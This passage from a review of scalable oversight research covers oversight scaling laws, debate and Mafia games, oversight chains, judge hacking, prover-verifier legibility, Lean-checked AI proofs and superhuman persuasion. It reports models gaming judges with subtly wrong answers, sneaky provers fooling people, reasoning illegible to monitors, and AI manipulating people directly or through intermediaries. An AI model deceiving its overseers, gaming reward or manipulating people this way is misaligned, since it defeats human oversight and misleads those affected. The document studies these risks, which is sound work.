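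These proofs provide little insight into fallible judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that formal analyses of debate usually treat the human's judgments as correct by definition. A real judge can get a small step wrong even after someone points to that step, as Kenton and colleagues' model judge did on the logic problems.

Michael and colleagues argue that a judge who can't follow the arguments should at least report being unsure. People can do this to some extent. When Khan and colleagues discarded human judgments with less than 75% confidence, they kept 65% of the questions, and the judges were right on 94% of those. Carro and colleagues applied the same cut-off to harder claims, and accuracy rose from 61% to only 74%.

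## How oversight success changes as the gap grows

Experiments with a few pairs of judges and debaters can show that weak judges struggle, but not how quickly oversight fails as the gap widens. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that rate in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They treated oversight as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat it, and had 14 language models play both roles against one another, so weak overseers often faced much stronger opponents.

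### Elo ratings

Every model received two Elo ratings in each game, one for its skill as an overseer and one for its skill as an opponent. Elo ratings come from chess, and only the difference between two players' ratings matters. If the overseer's rating is D points below the opponent's, then:

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

With equal ratings, D is 0 and the overseer wins half the games. A deficit of 100 points lowers the overseer's win rate to 36%, a deficit of 400 points lowers it to 1/11, or about 9%, and a deficit of 800 points lowers it to 1/101, or about 1%. An overseer who is 400 points ahead wins 91% of games.

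Engels and colleagues also measured the models' general ability, using their ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the one they prefer. The ratings ranged from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o.

### From general ability to skill at one task

A gap in general ability affects oversight only to the extent that it produces a gap in skill at the task. Engels and colleagues expect skill at a task to change with general ability in three phases. Below some level of general ability, a player can't do the task at all, and small improvements don't help, just as a slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Above that level, skill rises with ability, roughly in a straight line. Once a player has mastered the task, further ability adds nothing, so two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, even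 if one is much more intelligent.

Suppose skill at some game stays at 900 until general ability reaches 1,000, then rises by half a point for each point of ability until ability reaches 1,400, and stays constant after that. A model with a general rating of 1,200 has a skill of 1,000, and one rated 1,400 has a skill of 1,100. They differ by 200 points in general ability but only 100 in skill, so the weaker model wins 36% of games instead of the 24% it would win if the skill gap were also 200. A model rated 2,000 also has a skill of 1,100, so it plays this game no better than the model rated 1,400.

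Engels and colleagues tested the idea on a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by starting with 1 and then bringing the total to 6, 11, 16 and 21. The models wrote programs to play, and their results showed all three phases, with some irregularities among the weaker models. Skill stopped rising once models found the winning strategy.

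### Detectors and deceivers in Mafia

In the party game Mafia, one player secretly belongs to the Mafia and eliminates someone each night. The five villagers, who act as overseers, try to identify that player and vote each day on whom to remove. Models with higher general ratings played both roles better, but villagers' performance improved more with rating than the Mafia player's did.

This means the size of the gap alone can't predict the result. Suppose each point of general ability adds 1 point to the villagers' skill and half a point to the Mafia player's. If both sides gain 200 points of general ability, the gap stays the same, but the villagers' skill rises by 100 points relative to the Mafia player's.

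Other evidence suggests that detection depends less closely on general ability. In *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose*, Costa and Vicente (2025) ran 14,000 games of a smaller version of Mafia in which one villager must decide whether to believe a detective or the Mafia player. The small model Grok 3 Mini voted correctly 85.7% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4, a much more capable model overall, voted correctly 50.6% of the time, which is about chance, and ranked below a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

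Costa and Vicente fit their results with a formula that differs from Elo in how it treats the overseer:

log-odds of a Mafia win = villager's sensitivity × (Mafia player's skill − detective's skill)

A more sensitive villager responds more strongly to whichever speaker is more convincing. This helps if the honest detective is the better speaker but hurts if the liar is. Improving the overseer could therefore backfire when no honest speaker can match the stronger party's skill.

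### Judges and debaters

In the debate game, two models argue opposite sides before a judge. The judge was the overseer, and both debaters counted as the opponent. Judges with greater general ability performed better, but debaters with greater general ability were hardly better at defeating them. Engels and colleagues expected the debaters' result because the two debaters' skills should largely cancel out.

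The result held on three of the four question sets, but on the fourth, BoolQ, ability made little difference to either side. Each set had only 20 questions. More capable judges are also more likely to know the answers beforehand, so their higher scores don't necessarily mean they weigh arguments better. When Carro and colleagues tested model judges without planting beliefs in them, Gemini 3 Flash was right 93% of the time before reading a debate, far more often than the much smaller Gemma-3-4B.

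Of the other two games, the one about tampered computer code favoured opponents as ability rose, while the one that simulated containing an AI system favoured overseers.

Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for oversight methods that favour the overseer from the start and reward the overseer's ability more than the opponent's. Changing the rules of a method can also improve results. In the debate training that Kenton and colleagues studied, adding a round of rebuttal with a weakened judge raised the trained model's accuracy almost to the level reached with the normal judge and no rebuttal.

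### Chains of overseers

If a gap is too wide for direct oversight, people could try to cross it in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It resembles the series of models that Burns and colleagues used in training, except that here each overseer competes against the model it oversees.

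Every link has to hold, so the chances of success multiply. Suppose the total gap in general ability is G and the chain crosses it in n equal steps. Let A be the overseer's advantage, meaning how far an overseer's rating exceeds that of an opponent with the same general ability. If each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles (a slope of 1), then:

chance that the whole chain succeeds = [1 / (1 + 10^((G/n − A)/400))]^n

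The table applies this to a total gap of 400 points.

| Steps | Gap per step | Success with no advantage | Success with a 400-point advantage | Success with an 800-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 200 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 133 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 100 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

When the overseer has no advantage, a chain of four steps does worse than direct oversight. Each step succeeds 36% of the time, compared with 9% for direct oversight, but all four succeed less than 2% of the time. Smaller steps would not help, because the overseer wins only half its games even against an equal.

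With a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds half the time. Splitting it into two smaller steps raises each step's chance of success to 76%, so both succeed about 58% of the time (0.76 × 0.76). Beyond two steps, the extra chances to fail outweigh the benefit of narrower gaps.

Chains therefore help only where overseeing is the easier task and gives the overseer a large enough advantage. For a gap of 400 points, two steps beat one only if the advantage exceeds about 174 points. The best number of steps also depends on the total gap. When the advantage is very large, the best number approaches 2.3 steps for every 400 points of gap, or about six steps for a gap of 1,000 points.

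A chain can't help if the opponent's skill doesn't depend on its general ability. The first opponent in the chain is then as hard to oversee as the last, and every later step only adds another way to fail. This would apply to debate if debaters gained nothing from general ability.

Engels and colleagues point out that if oversight has to succeed repeatedly and one failure is permanent, the chance of avoiding failure shrinks exponentially over time. Even at the 94% success rate in the table, repeating the process every month would leave only about a 50% chance of getting through 11 months without a failure.

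### Estimated success at a gap of 400 points

Engels and colleagues applied this method to the lines they fitted to their games, choosing the best number of steps for each. At a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and 13.5% for Mafia. The rates fall further against stronger systems, and their blog post, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, puts success near zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points.

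Debate is an exception to that fall because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time. Its 51.7% success rate at that gap is therefore barely better than chance.

The paper says random players almost never win the other games, but this seems wrong for Mafia. With six players and one removed at random in each vote, the villagers would catch the Mafia player in 38% of games if play starts with a vote and 47% if it starts at night. Villagers could therefore do much better than the estimated 13.5% by ignoring everything the Mafia player said. The fitted lines can fall below these rates, so they probably exaggerate how badly oversight fails in this game.

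The estimates also go beyond the data. The weakest and strongest models were only 274 points apart, so no pair had a gap of 400. Engels and colleagues extended the straight lines past the models they had tested and assumed that neither side would plateau, although their own theory includes plateaus. Oversight could stop getting worse if opponents plateau first, or fail much sooner than estimated if overseers do.

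In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Canale (2026) gives another reason to distrust such extrapolation. The effort needed to keep a model safe may be the sum of several parts that grow at different rates, in which case the fastest-growing part eventually dominates, even if it is barely noticeable in small models. If the effort for a model of size x is x + x²/100, it rises from 1.01 to 11 between sizes 1 and 10, which looks almost proportional to size. At size 1,000 it is 11,000, about eleven times what a proportional rule would predict.

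Chatbot Arena ratings are also only a rough proxy for general ability, because they reflect which answers people like, including their style. The opponents in the games misbehaved because they were instructed to, and a model with aims of its own might act differently. A party game is also very different from supervising months of research. There is little evidence from real use to correct for these problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports no documented case of a leading AI company using this kind of scalable oversight in production.

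### Whether the gap or the overseer's own skill matters more

Nobody seems to have repeated the four games with the much stronger models of 2026. Canale, reviewing earlier research, still cites Engels and colleagues for the finding that oversight success falls as the capability gap grows. But newer experiments test the underlying idea that the gap determines the outcome.

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small models on school maths problems and rewarded them whenever a judge accepted their answers. The judge saw only the problem and the proposed solution. Over time the models produced more wrong answers that the judge accepted, such as a solution that was correct until its last line, which gave 5 + 8 + 28 as 31. Wang chose the table's two pairings in advance to separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge.

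| | 0.5B model, 3B judge | 1.5B model, 7B judge |
|---|---|---|
| Size of judge relative to model | 6.3 times | 4.9 times |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 27% | 22% |
| Wrong answers accepted late in training | 86% | 54% |
| Training steps until the judge was halfway to accepting every wrong answer | 26 | 90 |

The 3B judge gave way about 3.5 times sooner than the other judge, even though it had the larger lead over the model it was judging, so the gap does not explain the difference. Across all 12 pairings, judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones at the start accepted fewer wrong answers by the end (a correlation of −0.69). The size of the judge's lead was more weakly correlated with the number of wrong answers accepted (−0.30), and that correlation could be due to chance.

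Wang acknowledges that twelve pairings are too few to formally distinguish the two explanations. The judge was also at least as large as the model in nearly all of them, so the experiment provides little evidence about judges that are much less capable than the model.

The effect of the gap also varies with the task. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) measured how well a checker model's disagreement with another model reveals that model's mistakes. Checkers with a larger capability lead did better on trivia questions (a correlation of 0.63), but there was no clear trend on multiple-choice exam questions or school maths. On the exam questions, the best checkers were models of the same size from a different developer's family, which suggests that a difference between the models can matter more than a capability lead.

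These results fit the finding by Elasky and colleagues that the judge's problem-solving ability did not predict whether debate would help. A curve with general ability on one axis may leave out much of what makes an overseer effective.

### Chains in training and shared mistakes

Two 2026 experiments trained models in chains, with each model teaching a stronger one, and reached opposite results. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues had a teacher score each word of the student's own attempts at maths problems. A 14-billion-parameter student taught directly by a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher reached 77.7%. Every chain through models of intermediate size peaked lower. The intermediate teachers were more accurate than the smallest one, so accuracy alone did not make them better teachers.

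*Trust Functions* (2026) describes a successful chain on strategy games. The chain ran from a model with 0.6 billion parameters to one with 14 billion, and at each step the method kept only the teacher's labels that it rated as trustworthy. The final model scored 48.2, compared with 39.1 for a chain without filtering. It also beat students taught in a single step by either the weakest or the strongest of the smaller models. Filtering makes each link more reliable, which a chain needs in order to succeed. But the students in both experiments were not adversarial, so these chains were an easier case than the ones Engels and colleagues modelled.

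Their arithmetic also assumes that links fail independently, and they acknowledge that real links may not. In the two-step chain, where each link succeeds 76% of the time, independence gives the whole chain a 58% success rate. That rate would be 76% if the links always failed in the same situations and 52% if they never did.

Shared mistakes do more harm when developers add a second overseer to a link as a backup. If each overseer misses 20% of faults independently, only 4% get past both. If their blind spots are identical, the full 20% get past both, and the backup catches nothing the first overseer missed. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of models judging the same claims. At that correlation, 8% of faults would get past both overseers, rather than 4%. Choosing models from different families lowered the correlation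 but did not remove the blind spot.

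## Work that a weaker checker can verify

The overseers in the previous experiments had to work with whatever the stronger party produced. Developers can also train a strong model to write solutions that a much weaker checker can follow, a quality researchers call legibility.

### Training a model to be checkable

In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI trained a large model, the prover, to solve school maths problems for a small model, the verifier, which read each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. The verifier's pretraining used roughly a thousandth as much computation as the prover's.

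The training went in rounds. The researchers first trained the verifier on solutions they already knew to be right or wrong. They then trained provers in two roles, helpful and sneaky. Both were rewarded for solutions that the verifier rated highly, but the helpful prover's solutions had to be correct and the sneaky prover's had to be wrong. The verifier trained on these new solutions in the next round, so it learned to catch the latest tricks and the sneaky prover had to find others.

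Suppose a shop receives 12 boxes of 8 pencils and sells 30 pencils. A helpful prover might write that 12 × 8 = 96 and 96 − 30 = 66. A sneaky prover might multiply correctly but then subtract 30 from 86 instead of 96. Once the verifier has seen many solutions like this, a helpful prover does best by showing where every number comes from, because a solution that skips steps looks more like a sneaky one.

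Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to decide whether each solution was right. As training went on, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately, although the prover had learned only from the small model's ratings. This suggests that a small model can stand in for a hurried human reader. Unlike the studies of popular science articles, the experiment also measured whether readers could tell when a text was wrong.

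But people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. The verifier became harder to fool because it trained on each new batch of tricks, while the people did not. Average accuracy can hide this decline. Suppose 90 of 100 solutions come from a helpful prover and 10 from a sneaky one. If people's accuracy rises from 80% to 90% on the helpful solutions and falls from 60% to 40% on the sneaky ones, their overall accuracy still rises from 78% to 85%. Legibility training therefore makes an honest system easier to oversee but gives much less protection against one that is trying to deceive.

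### The cost of being legible

Kirchner and colleagues found that a prover trained only to get the right answer became more accurate but harder to check. People with limited time made nearly twice as many errors when checking its solutions as when checking those of a less heavily trained model. Legibility training avoided most of this loss of legibility but produced only about half the gain in accuracy, a shortfall the researchers call a legibility tax. For example, if ordinary training would raise a model's accuracy from 60% to 90%, legibility training would raise it to about 75%.

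Training a model to produce solutions that a weaker checker can verify can reduce its accuracy, so a developer competing on accuracy has an obvious reason not to do it. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes training one model only to solve problems and a second to rewrite its solutions in a form that a weak verifier can check. The second model has to keep the first one's answer, so the solver loses no accuracy. However, the rewritten argument may have little to do with how the solver reached its answer, in which case it helps someone check the answer but doesn't show what the solver was trying to do.

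*Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (Jose, 2025) studied the reasoning that 14 models wrote out before answering. Training for correct answers often made this reasoning hard for both people and AI monitors to read, though the final answers remained clear. Claude models were an exception. The reasoning also became less readable on harder questions, where a checker most needs it.

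Accuracy fell by 53% when models had to rely on only the readable parts of their working, so the unreadable parts seemed useful. Yet when a model attempted the same question several times, its more readable attempts were no less accurate. At least some models may therefore lose less accuracy by showing clear working than the legibility tax suggests.

### How a small program can check any proof

Formal mathematics goes much further by breaking an argument into steps so small that checking them takes no understanding. Suppose a checking program has one rule: a proof that contains "A" and "if A then B" may add "B". Given "12 is divisible by 4" and "if 12 is divisible by 4, then 12 is even", the proof may add "12 is even". The program only has to match patterns of symbols, so the meaning of "even" doesn't matter. Checking ten million such steps takes longer than checking ten, but it takes no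 more skill.

Real checkers such as Lean have more rules than this, but they work on the same principle. A fairly small program called the kernel decides whether to accept a proof. People and AI systems can use any method they like to build the proof, however obscure or unreliable, because the kernel checks every step of the finished version. A single well-hidden bad step, which could mislead a human judge in a debate, can't get past it.

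The checker can be far less capable than the prover. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the length of the Riemann hypothesis proof as 17.4 million lines, which would take a mathematician nearly 48 years to read at 1,000 lines a day.

Checking a proof can take a lot of computing power even when the kernel is small. In Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematician whom Anthropic asked to look at its formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem describes trying to run the 13 million lines of code. An ordinary computer soon ran out of memory, and the check succeeded only on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The kernel can also contain mistakes. In 2026, Lean turned out to have had a soundness bug, a flaw that can let a false proof through. Running a proof through a second, independently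 written checker reduces this risk, because a false proof would pass only if both programs had the same flaw.

### What people still have to read

The kernel confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people have to judge whether that statement means what they think it does. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena gives a plausible Lean version that is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, which makes 0³ + 0³ = 0³ a counterexample.

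That mistake is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the problem. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose someone accidentally restricts n to multiples of 4. Fermat proved the case n = 4, and the other multiples follow easily from it, so a short proof labeled "Fermat's Last Theorem" would pass the checker, even though the full theorem took more than 350 years to prove.

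An expert can spot such a slip in two lines of code, but some statements are much longer. Human experts have checked the definitions in Mathlib, Lean's main library, but a checker still has to read any definitions that a statement adds to them. According to Xena, just stating a formal version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib. The company Axiom's system has proved the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, and Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of them carefully.

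The proof itself is the best evidence that Axiom's definitions are right. If a definition described one of the groups wrongly, the list would probably be incomplete, so the statement that it is complete would be false and no proof could exist. This reasoning wouldn't work for the weakened version of Fermat's theorem, where the mistake makes the statement easier to prove.

People can also read too much into the existence of Lean code. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and 290 of the results came with Lean code. In about 38 of those (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but the main result in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who saw only "checked in Lean" would still have wrongly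 concluded that the main theorem had been checked.

### A proof that experts also understood

In November 2026, the startup Physical Superintelligence (PSI) announced a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture that people could follow as well as check. The conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are all 0 or 1 and whose output lies between 0 and 1. Roughly, if the output varies a lot, then flipping at least one of the inputs on its own must tend to change the output noticeably. It follows that on most random inputs, a quantum computer can't answer yes-or-no questions with exponentially fewer looks at the data than an ordinary computer.

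Earlier work on the conjecture shows why a formal check is useful. Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein posted a proof in 2019 but withdrew it after a reader found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma, as Aaronson recounts in *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*. If someone had translated the proof into Lean, the checker would have rejected that step at once.

According to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект за три дні довів математичну гіпотезу* (2026), PSI's system, running a non-public Anthropic model, found its proof on the third day of a run and then improved it twice, and Lean accepted every version. PSI then gave the proof to four researchers who had earlier proved a special case. Their *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026) is dated 7 November, the day after PSI's own announcement, *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (2026). PSI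 had told Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who posed the conjecture, about the proof several weeks before, so understanding it probably took weeks rather than months.

Blanc and colleagues explained the proof, which Lean can't do. They organised the argument into four main steps, related each to earlier research, and accepted a weaker numerical bound to make the central ideas easier to see. Anthropic's public models helped them, so AI helped narrow the capability gap it had created. InternetUA reports that Jim Halverson also checked the proof, but he helped lead the project at PSI, so the four outside researchers are more independent checkers.

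In *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*, Aaronson (2026) admits to not yet understanding the proof, but believes it because it has a Lean certificate and human experts have gone through it. Patients similarly trust a cardiologist without understanding the reasoning, but a false theorem can't get a certificate unless the checker is faulty. The certificate therefore makes it easier for a stronger party to persuade people of true claims but not false ones.

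### A proof that experts could only partly follow

The existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory is a harder case because people disagree more about what the proof should establish than about whether it is valid. Physicists have used the theory for decades to describe the forces between particles, but they relied on approximations. Nobody had shown that the exact theory makes mathematical sense in four dimensions. According to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросеть OpenAI поставила физиков в тупик*, OpenAI's model produced a proof in September 2026 and finished the formal version in October.

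OpenAI gave the material to the Nobel laureate David Gross, who formed a committee with four others. 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physicist's blog, describes those four. Arthur Jaffe is a leading figure in making theories like Yang-Mills mathematically rigorous, and Michael Douglas had followed progress on this problem for twenty years. Igor Klebanov and Nikita Nekrasov are mathematically skilled physicists without an obvious connection to the topic.

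On 3 November Douglas, Gross and colleagues reported that they were checking whether the Lean proof's definitions matched the standard ones and whether it agreed with the written proof. Lausson's *Après des semaines de frustration chez les mathématiciens, la preuve secrète d'OpenAI* (2026) reports that they put the Lean proof online on 10 November, about two weeks after OpenAI announced the result. The 1,147-page written proof had to wait, according to Lausson's earlier article, *Sous pression des mathématiciens, les physiciens chargés de vérifier la preuve secrète* (2026).

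*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee's statement of 25 November, explains that a computer settles whether the formal proof is valid, and that the hard question is "whether the theorem proved is the one announced". OpenAI's original formal theorem was "a bit too weak" to show that the constructed theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the construction passed them.

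The statement doesn't describe the weakness, but one could arise from the way researchers judge whether a quantum field theory exists. They list axioms that the theory must satisfy. *Formalization of QFT* (Douglas, Hoback et al., 2026) had already proved in Lean that a much simpler theory, in which particles never interact, satisfies one standard list in four dimensions. A theorem stating only that some theory satisfies those axioms would therefore be true even if Yang–Mills theory didn't exist. The formal statement has to specify which theory it means, and deciding what counts as specifying it takes knowledge of physics.

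No program could check this decision either. 4 gravitons had expected the problem to be partly social, in a field where one researcher might consider it solved and another might find the same solution completely unsatisfactory. The committee can't remove such disagreement, but its members know which objections other experts are likely to raise.

They also found that the proof doesn't properly credit the earlier work it relies on. Attribution errors don't affect whether a theorem is true, so no proof checker would detect them.

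However, Antipov reports that the committee members used OpenAI's Astra model to study the code and acknowledged that they still didn't fully understand the proof. Using the developer's own model is a weakness in the method. Lean guards against a shared blind spot in the proof's logic, but not in the definitions, which the committee had to judge. Asking a different company's model to look for mismatches would have been a useful extra check.

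Incomplete understanding also limits what people can do with the result. They know that the theory exists but may not know which ideas made the proof work, much as the grandmasters saw AlphaZero's moves without being told the reasons for them. The other half of the prize problem, showing that exciting the theory's fields takes a minimum amount of energy, was still open. A mathematician who understood the proof could better judge whether its methods might help solve that half.

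### Where correctness can't be stated exactly

Formal checking requires an exact statement to check, which most work lacks, even in subjects close to mathematics. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a test of 50 unpublished physics problems, on which GPT-6 Astra seemed to get nearly 90% right. When the testers gave it the human solutions and asked where it had gone wrong, it found subtle errors in those solutions, and its actual score turned out to be 49 out of 50.

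Four or five correct answers had therefore been marked wrong because of errors in the answer key. The physicists could recognise their own errors once someone pointed them out, which fits the finding that judges do better with a specific objection they can check. But the physicists could recheck a calculation, and when theory can't settle a question, they can often do an experiment.

A policy proposal is much harder to check. Suppose an AI system recommends that a city charge drivers £8 to enter the centre, and supplies a formal proof that this would cut traffic by 15%. The proof applies only to a particular model of the city, with assumptions about how many drivers would switch to buses, how shops would respond and whether the council would keep the charge after an election. Lean can confirm that the conclusion follows from these assumptions, but not that people in the city will behave as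 the model assumes.

In the Yang–Mills case, the committee had to check the definitions, and the computer could check the rest. With the congestion charge, nearly all the difficulty is in the part that people have to check, and they must also decide what a good result would be. A cut in traffic might be worth £8 a day to an office worker with a train station nearby but not to a night-shift nurse who has to drive. More formal detail can't settle how to weigh the office worker's interests against the nurse's, and a long proof could make the recommendation seem more certain than it is.

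An auditor can still verify the proposal's revenue calculation, and the city can run the charge for six months and count the cars. But a trial takes time, reveals little about effects ten years later, and comes too late if the harm is hard to reverse.

Legibility training runs into the same difficulty. Kirchner and colleagues could train their verifier because every maths problem had a known answer, so they could tell which solutions were helpful and which were sneaky. Nobody has such answers for policy proposals. A developer could use people's approval instead, but that would reward proposals for seeming sound to readers. Earlier models learned from this kind of reward to write wrong answers that human evaluators accepted.

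## Arguments about gaps far larger than any measured

Simonton predicted that a speaker far more intelligent than their followers would have almost no influence on them, but the study of managers included nobody far enough ahead to test this. The prediction also assumes that such a speaker would behave like a slightly cleverer manager, which might not be true of an AI system further ahead of adults than adults are ahead of small children. Nobody has observed a gap that large, so people who disagree about its effects rely on arguments and indirect evidence from current systems.

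### Reasons that nobody can follow

The simplest argument for a barrier applies the comprehension model to an extreme case. Suppose an AI system advises a government to close a port, based on how 4,000 forecasts about shipping, weather and prices fit together. No minister could hold all of that in mind, even after years of study. Ministers would also have good reason to refuse, because a mistaken or dishonest system could give an equally baffling explanation. As the systems' reasoning became stranger, people would reject more of their advice.

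The online essay *Levels of superpersuasion* gives further reasons for doubt. Early cinema audiences crouched when a filmed train came towards them, but better films have never sent people running for the exits, because viewers know they are in a cinema. The essay argues that people likewise know when they are talking to a machine, and can close the laptop if it starts to berate them. (This protection disappears if the machine passes for a person.) Ordinary persuasion also tends to involve an exchange, such as an employer offering money or a friend offering company, and intelligence alone supplies neither.

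Limits on communication could constrain even a brilliant speaker. A superhuman chess program that can use only half its pieces will lose to a mediocre player, and a superhuman persuader limited to 500 words could have a similar handicap. A system that matched history's most charismatic leaders and tailored its approach to each of a great many people could still have enormous influence, but anything more powerful would be surprising, according to the essay.

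### Chaos and the limits of prediction

Manipulating someone is easier if you can predict how they will react. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, argue that even an unlimited intelligence might be unable to predict people reliably, because parts of human behaviour may be chaotic, meaning that small uncertainties grow exponentially.

In pinball, according to *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold with each collision. If a player knows the position to within a millionth of the table's width, the uncertainty covers the whole table by the ninth collision. Measuring a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by only about four collisions.

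Heninger and Johnson report that single neurons and small networks of neurons can behave chaotically in some circumstances but not in others. It is an open question whether the brain as a whole amplifies tiny uncertainties into different decisions. They think some important aspects of behaviour are probably unpredictable, which would make precise, long-term control of a person harder.

They also acknowledge that the statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a given day ten years from now, but January will almost certainly be colder than July. An advertiser similarly needs to know which of two advertisements sells more, not which customers will buy. Chaos is therefore a better reason to doubt that anyone could control one person's every action than to doubt that they could shift the opinions of a crowd.

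*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* replies that the same reasoning would wrongly imply that humans can't plan. It adds that chaotic systems can sometimes be controlled without being predicted. For example, a double pendulum swings chaotically, but rapid vibration can hold it upright. In the online discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, one commenter points out that an expert pinball player keeps the ball where the flippers can control it, and another notes that ordinary people manipulate one another all the time.

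However, this kind of control needs repeated contact. Another commenter suggests that if a system has to keep correcting a chaotic mind, a nature retreat would be enough to clear its influence. Someone who consults the same assistant every morning would not get that break. In experiments, the AI systems' persuasive effects faded over several months, though ordinary forgetting could explain that equally well.

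### How much superiority persuasion requires

People who expect superhuman persuasion often argue that a system wouldn't need anything like mind control. Humans have founded religions, led revolutions and taken over governments. A system only slightly more persuasive than the best of them could presumably do the same, and it could talk to millions of people at once.

A system far more persuasive than any human might not need a new method. Suppose ten human persuaders have different styles, each of which would win over 30% of people, and success with one style is independent of success with the others. A system that mastered all ten and chose the right one for each listener would win over 97% of people (1 − 0.7¹⁰). But people who resist one style may also resist the others. If the same 30% fell for every style, combining them would gain nothing. *Levels of superpersuasion* expresses doubt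 that tailoring messages to individuals works much better than sorting people into about 100 types, and information about the listener made little difference in the largest experiment on AI persuasion.

A system could also work through people. It can write speeches for a politician who can meet voters in person, as the system can't, and voters who would distrust the system may never learn of its role. It could help many ambitious people at once and concentrate on the ones who succeed. This answers much of the argument from distrust, since the system would have to win over only a few intermediaries.

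Sceptics reply that famous persuaders owed much of their success to circumstances. Rasputin gained influence over the Russian royal family largely because they believed he could heal their son, and others noticed his influence and murdered him. An AI system could wait for favourable circumstances, as Lenin did for years before war gave him an opportunity. But it would still face opponents, who might have AI systems too. In debates, much of the gain from greater skill cancels out when both sides have it, so a modest improvement in persuasion seems most dangerous when only one side has it.

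Another doubt is that humans may be closer to the limit in persuasion than in mathematics, because persuading others has probably affected people's chances of having children for a very long time, while proving theorems has not. This is plausible for face-to-face charm but less so for written argument, where AI systems have already beaten elite debaters.

Reports of people becoming psychotic after long conversations with chatbots are weaker evidence of persuasive ability than they seem. According to a reply quoted from the discussion of *My brush with superhuman persuasion*, such cases are relatively rare, and causing psychosis is not necessarily persuasion. Harm to a few vulnerable people does not show that a system can lead them, or anyone else, towards a goal it has chosen.

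### Whether capable models can predict less capable people

A system that speaks at its listener's level has to know what that level is. Researchers can already ask models to predict how people will answer questions, to test whether general ability brings this knowledge.

More capable models are mostly better at predicting people's opinions and everyday judgements. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate representative samples of Americans in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted correlated at 0.85 with the real ones, and its predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

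*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested how well 45 models predict the way groups of people answer questions about politics, moral dilemmas and other subjects. A model scores 100 if its prediction matches people's answers exactly and 0 if it does no better than an even split across the options. For example, if 80% of people choose the first of two options and a model predicts 70%, it scores about 67 because it has covered two thirds of the distance from 50% to 80%. The best model averaged 40.8. Larger models did better, and SimBench scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on a test of broad knowledge and reasoning.

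In *CogGym*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same trend across 258 experiments on common sense, although models improved much more slowly at matching people than at mathematics or coding. The best model explained 59% of the variation in people's average answers to text questions, compared with 93% for other people. Wu and colleagues found no sign that superhuman models match people less well. But only 11 experiments had usable accuracy figures, and on those Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 73%, compared with 79% for people, so the results can't show much about models that are far better than people.

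In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked more than 20 models how hard exam questions would be for students. GPT-5's estimates correlated with the real difficulty at 0.34, compared with 0.44 for the older GPT-4.1. Advanced models tended to underestimate the difficulty, much like people with the curse of knowledge. They also struggled to imitate weak students because they kept getting the answers right. Averaging estimates made from the viewpoints of different kinds of students raised GPT-5's correlation to 0.47, so better instructions could fix some of the problem.

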